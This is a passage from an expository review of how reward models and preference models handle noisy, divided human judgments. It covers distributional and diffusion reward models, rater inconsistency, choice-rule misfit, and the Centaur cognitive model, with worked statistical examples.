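In the next table, AUC is the probability that a model's measure of disagreement is higher for a random pair from the stricter diverging group than for a random pair outside it. For standard reward models, a smaller reward difference counts as more disagreement. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The baseline distributional model, from earlier work, did not account for ties or preference strength.

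| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 0.651 | 0.494 | – | – |
| Nemotron | 0.638 | 0.400 | – | – |
| Logistic, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Logistic, all votes | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Regression, combined labels | – | – | 0.669 | 0.488 |
| Regression, all votes | – | – | 0.675 | 0.481 |
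| Baseline distributional model | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Normal curves, trained on vote shares | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Probabilities of scores 1 to 5 | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

The best distributional models improved the AUC by about 0.16 and left accuracy almost unchanged. On MultiPref, the logistic model trained on majority labels and the normal-curve model differ in accuracy by only 0.001, but only the normal-curve model has any success at identifying divisive pairs.

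The AUC has a noise ceiling too. If $p$ were 0.8 on every pair, even a perfect model would score 0.5 at predicting which pairs split four raters. In the example with frequencies of 0.95 and 0.65, a perfect model would score 0.81. The estimates are also imprecise, because only about 55 of the 500 MultiPref test pairs would be in the stricter group, which gives a standard error of about 0.04.

Still, AUCs of 0.615 and 0.648 are hard to explain if every pair has the same distribution of votes. Some disagreement is predictable from the text, and standard reward differences don't capture it. This does not prove that the standard models' choice probabilities are wrong, since pairs could differ in how strongly people prefer an answer instead of in the share who prefer each one.

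### A diffusion model of ratings

The normal-curve model can't represent an answer that some people rate highly and others poorly, with few in between. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction with a method borrowed from image generation. A language model first encodes the prompt and answer. Guided by that encoding, a small network then turns random noise into a reward in ten denoising steps. Repeating this from 32 random starts gives a distribution of rewards that can have several peaks.

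The researchers compared these distributions with the individual ratings in HelpSteer2. Their most useful baseline predicted the same overall distribution of scores for every answer. Lower numbers are better.

| Distance from people's ratings | Diffusion, helpfulness | Fixed, helpfulness | Diffusion, correctness | Fixed, correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein | 0.804 | 1.030 | 0.846 | 1.019 |
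| Jensen–Shannon | 0.215 | 0.231 | 0.251 | 0.224 |
| Sum of absolute differences | 0.907 | 1.012 | 1.006 | 0.994 |

Wasserstein distance is the average distance ratings would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other, so being off by a small amount adds little to it. The other two measures directly compare the share of ratings at each score. The diffusion model was better on all three measures for helpfulness, but the fixed distribution was better on two of the three for correctness.

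These distances include a lot of sampling noise. Suppose the true shares of the five scores for an answer are 5%, 10%, 20%, 35% and 30%. With only four ratings, the sum of absolute differences between even a perfect prediction and the observed shares would average 0.76. The diffusion model's 0.907 may therefore be closer to the best possible value than it looks, and its lead over the fixed distribution may be more important.

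Wang and colleagues also found that the model's predicted distributions more often had separate peaks when raters disagreed. For helpfulness, the share with separate peaks was 37.6% when ratings differed by at most one point, 55.5% when they differed by two or more, and 63.2% when an answer received both low and high ratings. A model with no information about disagreement would have had similar shares in all three groups, so the increase is evidence that the model can predict some of the disagreement, although it does not show that the predicted distributions have the right shape.

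### Twenty-five ratings per answer

With 25 ratings per item, sampling noise is much smaller. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 25 ratings for each of 750 chatbot answers and 500 pairs of answers. The 50 prompts were open-ended, such as a request for a metaphor about time, so many replies could be equally good. The researchers compared people's average ratings with scores from 56 language models, six leading reward models and four language models acting as judges. Each of the 56 language models' scores was based on the probability the model assigned to the answer.

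The correlation between the models' scores and people's ratings fell substantially on items that divided the raters, and it also fell when Jiang and colleagues kept only answers of similar quality. Both results held for ratings of single answers and for pairwise comparisons, and with several ways of choosing the items. The researchers argue that reward models give different scores to answers that people, on average, consider equally good.

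However, we would expect lower correlations on these items even if the models' errors were no larger. Suppose people's average ratings and a model's errors both have a standard deviation of 0.6. The correlation is then 0.71. Among answers of similar quality, the standard deviation of the ratings might be only 0.3, and the same errors would give a correlation of 0.45.

High disagreement can have a similar effect, because an answer with many high and low ratings usually has an average near the middle of the scale. The average is also less precise when ratings vary more. The smallest group of disputed answers, the top 2%, contained 15 answers, too few for a reliable correlation.

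For reward models that use the logistic rule, a researcher could use the 500 pairs for a more direct test by comparing $q$ with the share of raters who preferred each answer. With 25 votes and a prediction near 0.5, the smallest error detectable on one pair is about 0.28, which is small enough to catch a model that predicts 0.9 on an evenly split pair.

### Pairs on which reward models disagree

Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, selected pairs by the models' predictions instead of human votes. They looked for items on which two models make very different predictions, as Golan and colleagues did with controversial images.

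They generated five answers to each of 1,000 prompts and scored them with ten reward models. They rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1, giving $s_A$ for one model and $s_B$ for another. The disagreement between the two models about answers $a_1$ and $a_2$ is then

$$\left|\,[s_A(a_1)-s_A(a_2)]-[s_B(a_1)-s_B(a_2)]\,\right|$$

For each of the 45 combinations of two models, the researchers kept the ten answer pairs with the most disagreement, 450 in all. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the better answer in each pair. On a sample of 200 pairs, its choice matched the majority vote of three human researchers 94.5% of the time.

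Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B agreed with Claude on 91.6% of its pairs. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest agreement, 24.9%, even though it had ranked much higher on the benchmark RewardBench2. The rankings were stable when the researchers repeated the procedure with new prompts and answers.

These percentages are not ordinary error rates, because when two models prefer different answers, exactly one of them agrees with Claude. The ten agreement rates average 49.9%, so the two models must have disagreed on almost every selected pair. Ten much better reward models would also average about 50% if they disagreed this way on every pair.

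The rescaling may also affect the results, because it depends on each model's lowest and highest scores. One extreme score can shrink the differences between all of that model's other scores. The formula would then mostly select pairs on which the other model was very confident.

Luo and colleagues describe five pairs that illustrate the models' errors. Some models scored short answers higher when the question called for a detailed explanation, and some failed to detect differences in literary quality or technical reasoning. Five examples can't establish how common these errors are, but they suggest which groups of ordinary pairs to test. Such a test would need the individual votes, because a majority label doesn't show how confident the model should be.

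Luo and colleagues also used 4,500 pairs selected in this way to train a reward model further. Its overall score on RewardBench2 rose from 0.568 to 0.599, and its score on prompts with several equally good answers rose from 0.570 to 0.641. But its scores for safety and for answering the question asked fell.

### What happens when a system maximizes the reward

A reward model's error on one kind of answer matters more when a system uses the reward to choose answers or to learn how to write them. Suppose a chatbot writes an unnecessarily long answer 5% of the time, and the reward model always scores these answers above the others. If the system generates 32 answers and returns the one with the highest reward, it will return an unnecessarily long answer 81% of the time.

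Training can have the same effect. Developers usually maximize the reward minus a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the original probability of answer $y$, $r(y)$ its reward and $\beta$ the size of the penalty, the best possible result of this training is

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

With $\beta=1$, an error of 2.2 in favor of long answers, as in the earlier example with length pairs, multiplies the odds of a long answer by 9. If all answers are otherwise equally good, long answers then rise from 5% to 32% of the total. With $\beta=0.25$, they rise to more than 99%. Errors that vary unpredictably from prompt to prompt can also mislead training, but they don't push the chatbot consistently toward one habit.

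Experiments confirm part of this argument. Wang and colleagues had reward models choose the best of up to 32 answers on five benchmarks with checkable answers, including mathematics and programming. Some models became less accurate or stopped improving as the number of answers grew, while the diffusion models' average accuracy rose throughout. These results show that choosing from more answers can make a flawed reward model's choices worse, but they don't show whether errors on one particular kind of answer were responsible.

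Wang and colleagues also trained the same chatbot with each of three reward models. Its score on the benchmark MT-Bench rose from 59.4 to 71.5 with ArmoRM and 73.6 with FsfairX, which both give each answer a single fixed reward, and to 74.8 with the diffusion model. Even imperfect reward models can therefore be useful, and the choice among these three changed the score much less than the training did.

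Zhang and colleagues argue that training with standard reward models would lead chatbots to serve one point of view where people disagree. They did not train a chatbot to test this, but they found a related problem in evaluation. They used a distributional reward model to pick the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges chatbots' answers. In 21 of them, some chatbots complied with a request that others refused, and the judge always preferred the answer that complied. A developer who used these scores to choose a chatbot would be selecting against refusals, regardless of how many people preferred them.

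Distributional rewards offer some protection. Wang and colleagues ranked answers by $\mu-0.4\sigma$ instead of by their average reward $\mu$, which penalizes answers whose rewards vary widely. This improved the choice of answers in every setting, but by less than 0.4 percentage points. The penalty works only if $\sigma$ is large where the reward is wrong. If a model confidently overrates long answers, $\sigma$ is small and the penalty barely lowers their scores. To catch such an error, developers would need people to vote on long and short answers from the chatbot as training changes it.

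## Patterned residuals that do not come from a wrong reward

In the earlier example with length pairs, the reward model predicts 0.9 for the longer answer, but people split evenly. The model may overrate length, but the residuals would look the same if half the raters liked long answers and half disliked them, or if raters skimmed long answers and guessed. Judgments that depend on the previous judgment can also create a pattern. Lowering the reward for length would improve the fit in every case, but it is the right correction only if people care less about length than the model assumes. Separating these causes usually requires repeated answers from the same people.

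### People who disagree with each other

A pooled frequency of 0.5, meaning that half of all answers on a pair favor A, can arise in different ways. Everyone may be undecided and choose A half the time, or half the people may choose A 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time.

Asking the same people again shows whether they are undecided or have firm preferences. An undecided person gives the same answer twice with probability $0.5^2+0.5^2=0.50$. A person who picks their preferred answer 90% of the time does so with probability $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$. Asking about 20 people twice would usually be enough to tell these two cases apart, provided they don't repeat their first answer from memory.

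More generally, if the pooled frequency is $p$ and the individual frequencies have a variance of $V$ between people, the expected agreement is

$$p^2+(1-p)^2+2V$$

Any agreement above $p^2+(1-p)^2$ is therefore evidence that people differ. In the example, $V$ is 0.16.

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) analyzed the answers of 52 people who decided which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The study repeated six of the decisions up to 20 times over two weeks. In one of them, the first patient had an elderly dependent and had waited longer, while the second would gain more years of life. The answers split 52.9% to 47.1%, but on average each person gave their own more frequent answer 86.4% of the time. With 20 repeats, people who answered by flipping a coin would score about 59% on this measure, because it counts whichever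 option they happened to choose more often. The near-even split therefore came largely from disagreement between people. A model that makes one prediction for everybody can do no better than about 0.53 here, which would describe hardly any of these people.

### People who differ only in consistency

People can also agree completely about values and still produce misfit when a researcher combines their answers. Suppose two people follow the logistic rule with a scale $s$ that multiplies the reward difference:

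$$q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose two respondents have the same rewards but different scales, 0.5 and 2. The one with a scale of 0.5 chooses the less valuable option more often. If a researcher pools their answers to items with a value difference of 0.5 and fits a single curve, the fitted scale is about 1.21.

| Value difference | Scale 0.5 | Scale 2 | Pooled frequency | Single curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
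| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 1.5 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The curve becomes more overconfident as the reward difference grows. With 100 answers at a difference of 3, the standardized residual would be about −4. The researcher could remove the misfit by shrinking that difference from 3 to 1.9, as if each extra unit of value mattered less than the last. The new model would fit the pooled answers, but its rewards would be wrong for both people.

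Collecting more pooled answers would not reveal the mistake, because the average of two logistic curves is another rising curve. The pooled answers of these two people therefore look exactly like those of identical people who follow a different choice rule. Fitting each person separately would recover the same rewards for both, with a different scale for each.

### A wrong choice rule

If the rewards are right and everyone follows the same rule, but the model uses the wrong one, the residual depends only on the reward difference. In the length example, a researcher could compare the length pairs with other pairs for which the model also predicts 0.9. If people choose the predicted answer 80% of the time in both groups, the likely problem is the rule. If the model's predictions are right for the other pairs, the problem is related to length.

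A pattern in the residuals that follows length still might not come from the reward for length, because noise can also vary between items. In the games that Zhu and colleagues studied, noise varied with the complexity of the game.

A researcher can also test whether any rule based on reward differences could fit the choices. Suppose a person chooses A over B more often than C over D. If their choice probabilities rise with the difference between fixed rewards, they must also choose A over C more often than B over D, because $r_A-r_B>r_C-r_D$ implies $r_A-r_C>r_B-r_D$. A clear violation rules out every model of this kind. The test works best on one person's repeated answers, since pooling choices from people with different rewards can also produce a violation.

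### Noise or a change of mind

A person's answers to the same question can differ because of noise or because their preferences have changed. If the only cause is noise of constant strength, two answers from the same day differ as often as two answers a week apart. If preferences drift, agreement falls as the time between answers grows.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people to make 60 kidney decisions in each of three to five sessions. Six decisions appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their more frequent answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the decision. The researchers also fitted a logistic model to each person's answers in each session. The models' predictions agreed less when the sessions were further apart, but the correlation was only −0.12, so time explained little of the instability.

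Such comparisons need a baseline, because models fitted to small samples differ even if the person hasn't changed. When Boerstler and colleagues fitted random forests to separate sessions from the same person, the models agreed on 79.6% of all possible decisions. Models fitted to simulated people who followed a fixed rule without error agreed on only 88.6%. More than half of the disagreement between sessions could therefore come from the fitting, and ordinary noise in people's answers would cause further disagreement.

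Much of the instability occurred on close calls. In the evenly split kidney decision, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. They were also more consistent when a model of their choices scored the two patients further apart. The logistic rule already allows for less consistent answers on close calls, so this pattern is not a misfit.

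Some people do seem to have changed, however. Keswani and colleagues identified a group whose answers and fitted models were both unstable. A neural reward model's error rate was 16 percentage points higher on this group than on the stable group. Noise alone could explain that gap, but in three of four tests the error rate also rose with the number of decisions since training, which constant noise would not cause.

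The stable group changed in another way, by relying on fewer patient features in later sessions. They might have been tired, or worked out what mattered to them. A developer would want to ignore the change in the first case and learn from it in the second, but the choices look the same in both, so the researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons.

### Unstable ratings of chatbot answers

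In the data that developers use to train reward models, the same person rarely rates the same content twice. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such repeats in two data sets. In PRISM, which contains people's ratings of chatbot answers, they found 44 cases in which one person's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the same greeting three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

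In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. The researchers found three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, the same person's scores for the two wordings differed by more than 30 points. Nobody rated an identical prompt twice, so we can't tell whether people's scores would have differed just as much without the change in wording.

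Raters with above-median inconsistency scored prompts 13.2 points lower for harm on average, and excluding highly inconsistent raters changed the majority label on 18.6% of prompts. A reward model trained on everyone's labels could therefore underrate harm in a patterned way. But someone who scores every prompt near 100 will look consistent because the scale leaves little room to vary, which could account for part of the difference. Excluding the same number of raters at random would also change some majority labels.

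Ghafouri and colleagues propose sorting answers into four kinds. They sorted the 44 PRISM cases as follows: 25 answers from people with no real opinion, 14 preferences formed on the spot, 4 mistakes in doing the task, and 1 genuine preference. These counts are less solid than the retest data because they depend on the researchers' judgment of the content. For example, the researchers classified a changed rating of a greeting as having no opinion, but a changed rating of an answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model as a preference formed on the spot. The counts also cover only cases selected for large changes.

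The paper recommends excluding answers with no opinion behind them or giving them less weight, but leaves open whether this would improve a reward model. It also notes that retesting can miss differences in how raters interpret a question. One rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative and another may always take it to mean emotionally supportive, yet both can be consistent when retested.

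### Choices and stated values

Economists often measure preferences both by asking people to choose between a lottery and a sure amount and by asking what sure amount they would value as much as the lottery. People tend to choose the safer option more often than their stated values imply. Many researchers have concluded that people have no stable preferences, or that one of the methods is biased.

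*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that noise can produce the same gap. Suppose a person values a lottery at \$12, and normally distributed noise shifts that value with a standard deviation of \$4 when they choose and \$2 when they state a value. They will choose a sure \$10 over the lottery 31% of the time but state a value below \$10 only 16% of the time.

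The researchers then re-analyzed 323 experiments from earlier literature and 424 from two recent studies. Under the standard test, which expects identical frequencies, choices and valuations differed significantly in 67% of the earlier experiments and 55% of the recent ones. The researchers then allowed the amount of noise to differ, but assumed that preferences and noise were symmetric and unrelated to each other. Stable preferences then require only that most responses favor the same option under both methods. Only 20% of the earlier experiments and 12% of the recent ones clearly violated this requirement.

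The recent studies had both choices and valuations from the same people, which allowed a more sensitive test. Assuming normal distributions, the researchers estimated the average preference from each method in 84 groups of experiments. The two estimates differed significantly in 77% or 82% of the groups, depending on how they fitted the model. Preferences therefore seemed to depend on the method, but choices implied more caution than valuations, as economists expected, in only about half of the groups. This result could partly reflect the assumption of normality, because the stated values were asymmetric, with a median \$2.77 above their mean.

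O'Donoghue and colleagues propose that future experiments collect choices and valuations from the same people, and that researchers state which assumptions about noise each test requires. Likewise, if pairwise choices and numerical ratings of chatbot answers seem to favor different answers, one method may be noisier than the other.

### How Centaur exceeded the noise ceiling

A person's earlier answers can also help predict the next one. Centaur, the language model used earlier as a reference for finding residuals, receives everything a participant has done so far in an experiment. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) found that it scored well above the estimated noise ceilings for both the choices13k gambles and choices between sooner and later rewards.

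No model could do this if it used only the item, but Centaur also had the participant's history. When the researchers made it predict each answer independently, its performance fell to about half the estimated ceiling, roughly matching specialized psychological models.

A person's earlier answers can improve predictions on the pair where people have firm but opposite preferences. Without any history, the best log loss is 0.69. After one earlier answer to the same pair, a model can predict that the person will repeat it with probability 0.82, which lowers the best log loss to 0.47 without any new information about the options.

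In this example, the earlier answer reveals what kind of person is answering. Earlier answers can also influence later ones, for instance if people avoid giving the same response many times in a row. Independent prompts remove both kinds of information, so the drop in Centaur's performance doesn't show which kind the model was using.

An experiment can separate the influence of the preceding item from that of the person's tastes by choosing the preceding item at random. A randomly chosen item is unrelated to the person's tastes, so if it changes the next answer, the answers depend on each other. If every participant sees the items in the same order, this influence will affect the same items each time and look like a wrong reward.

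### Predicting the next choice and acting alone

A model that receives a person's real history can predict well without being able to behave like a person. Suppose someone makes 100 choices between two options and switches only once. A model that always predicts a repeat of the previous choice will be right on 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but it will never switch when it makes its own choices.

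Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur in both ways on three tasks. In the first, one option gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the probabilities swapped after 50 trials. The choices to predict came from 32 runs of a simple learning model instead of people. Centaur predicted them better than Llama, the language model it was built on. But when Centaur received the results of its own choices, it shifted only weakly toward the better option after the swap, and in some runs it never shifted. Llama behaved more like the learning model than Centaur did.

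In the second task from Hou's benchmark, 31 participants chose between two uncertain options. The experimenter told them what to pick for the first four choices. They then had either one or six free choices, and they explored more when they had six. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as a specialized model did. When Centaur made the choices itself, it didn't explore more with six free choices, and its choices didn't improve over the six trials as people's did.

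The third was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training data. In this dataset, 375 students had to discover a hidden rule for matching cards and notice when it changed. A specialized four-parameter model did better than Centaur at both predicting and acting. When Centaur acted, it kept using old rules and abandoned correct ones much more often than people did.

Binz and colleagues had reported better results from their own simulations of the second task, in which Centaur earned and explored about as much as people did. They compared estimates of how much people and Centaur valued information, whereas Namazova and colleagues compared how often each made the better choice. This difference may explain part of the disagreement.

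Hou found a similar gap with Minitaur, a smaller version of Centaur. On the card-sorting test, Minitaur predicted people's choices better than the six other open models, but its log loss was 1.34, only slightly better than the 1.39 expected from guessing. When it made the choices itself, it was correct 28% of the time, compared with 50% for people.

The rule that turns probabilities into actions can also distort a model's behavior. In another of Hou's tasks, the better of two options kept changing. Minitaur chose the same option on all 800 trials, even though the probability it gave that option varied from 0.56 to 0.93. The test always took the more probable option, so none of this variation affected the choices.

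Hou's benchmark also includes misfit caused by memory. People learned from feedback which of three responses was correct for each stimulus, and they were 12.7 percentage points less accurate with six stimuli than with two. Given the same histories, a model called Nox was 86% accurate overall but lost only 4.8 points with the larger set. A simulated learner that never forgot lost nothing. Even a model that has learned the correct value of every response will therefore overestimate people's accuracy on large sets. To remove this pattern, a researcher would have to add forgetting to the model without changing the values.

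Other critics doubt that better prediction would make Centaur a theory of the mind. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that it proposes no mechanisms of memory or learning and could fit data that no person would produce, such as memories that become easier to recall as time passes. This flexibility is useful in a reference model, which should capture regularities whatever their source, but it also means that a good prediction does not show what caused the regularity. Orr and colleagues add that Centaur read text descriptions of experiments in which people may have seen images or worked under time pressure, and that nobody had tested people on the text versions. Some residuals could come from that difference.

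### Which observation identifies which cause

The table lists the observation that best identifies each cause.

| Cause of the pattern | Observation that points to it |
|---|---|
| People have different preferences | People repeat their own answers more often than the pooled frequency implies |
| People differ only in consistency | Separate fits give each person the same rewards but a different scale |
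| The model uses the wrong choice rule | Items with the same predicted probability have the same residual, whatever their features |
| Preferences change over time | A person's answers agree less as the time between them grows |
| Wording affects the answers | Answers differ more between two wordings than between two showings of one wording |
| Answers depend on earlier ones | A randomly chosen earlier item changes the answer |
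| The reward is wrong | The residual follows one feature within each person's answers, and items without that feature fit well |

The evidence for a wrong reward is the least conclusive, because it assumes that the feature doesn't also change the amount of noise. Someone who chooses the longer answer 60% of the time might care little about length, or might care a great deal but find long answers hard to compare. Under the logistic rule, a reward difference of 0.4 with a scale of 1 gives a probability of 0.6, and so does a difference of 2 with a scale of 0.2. If the scale can vary freely between items, no number of choices will distinguish these explanations.

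If noise is symmetric, the choices at least show which option the person values more, but if it isn't, they may not show even that. O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that if noise only has to average zero, any choice frequency strictly between 0 and 1 is compatible with any preference. Suppose a person values a lottery at \$100, but when choosing they overvalue it by \$15 on 80% of occasions and undervalue it by \$60 on the rest. The errors average zero. Given a choice between the lottery and a sure \$110, they will take the lottery 80% of the time, even though they value it at only \$100.

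*Time will tell* (2018) describes this as a general limit: without assumptions about the noise, researchers can infer nothing about preferences from choices, and they cannot check those assumptions by observing the noise directly. It also shows that response times can supply some of the missing information. If people decide faster when the options seem further apart, the person in the example will choose the lottery slowly, because it seems only \$5 better, and the sure amount quickly, because it seems \$70 better. A researcher who saw those times would have reason not to infer a preference for the lottery from its 80% share. With chatbot answers, the researcher would first have to subtract reading time, since a long answer takes longer to judge even when the preference is clear.
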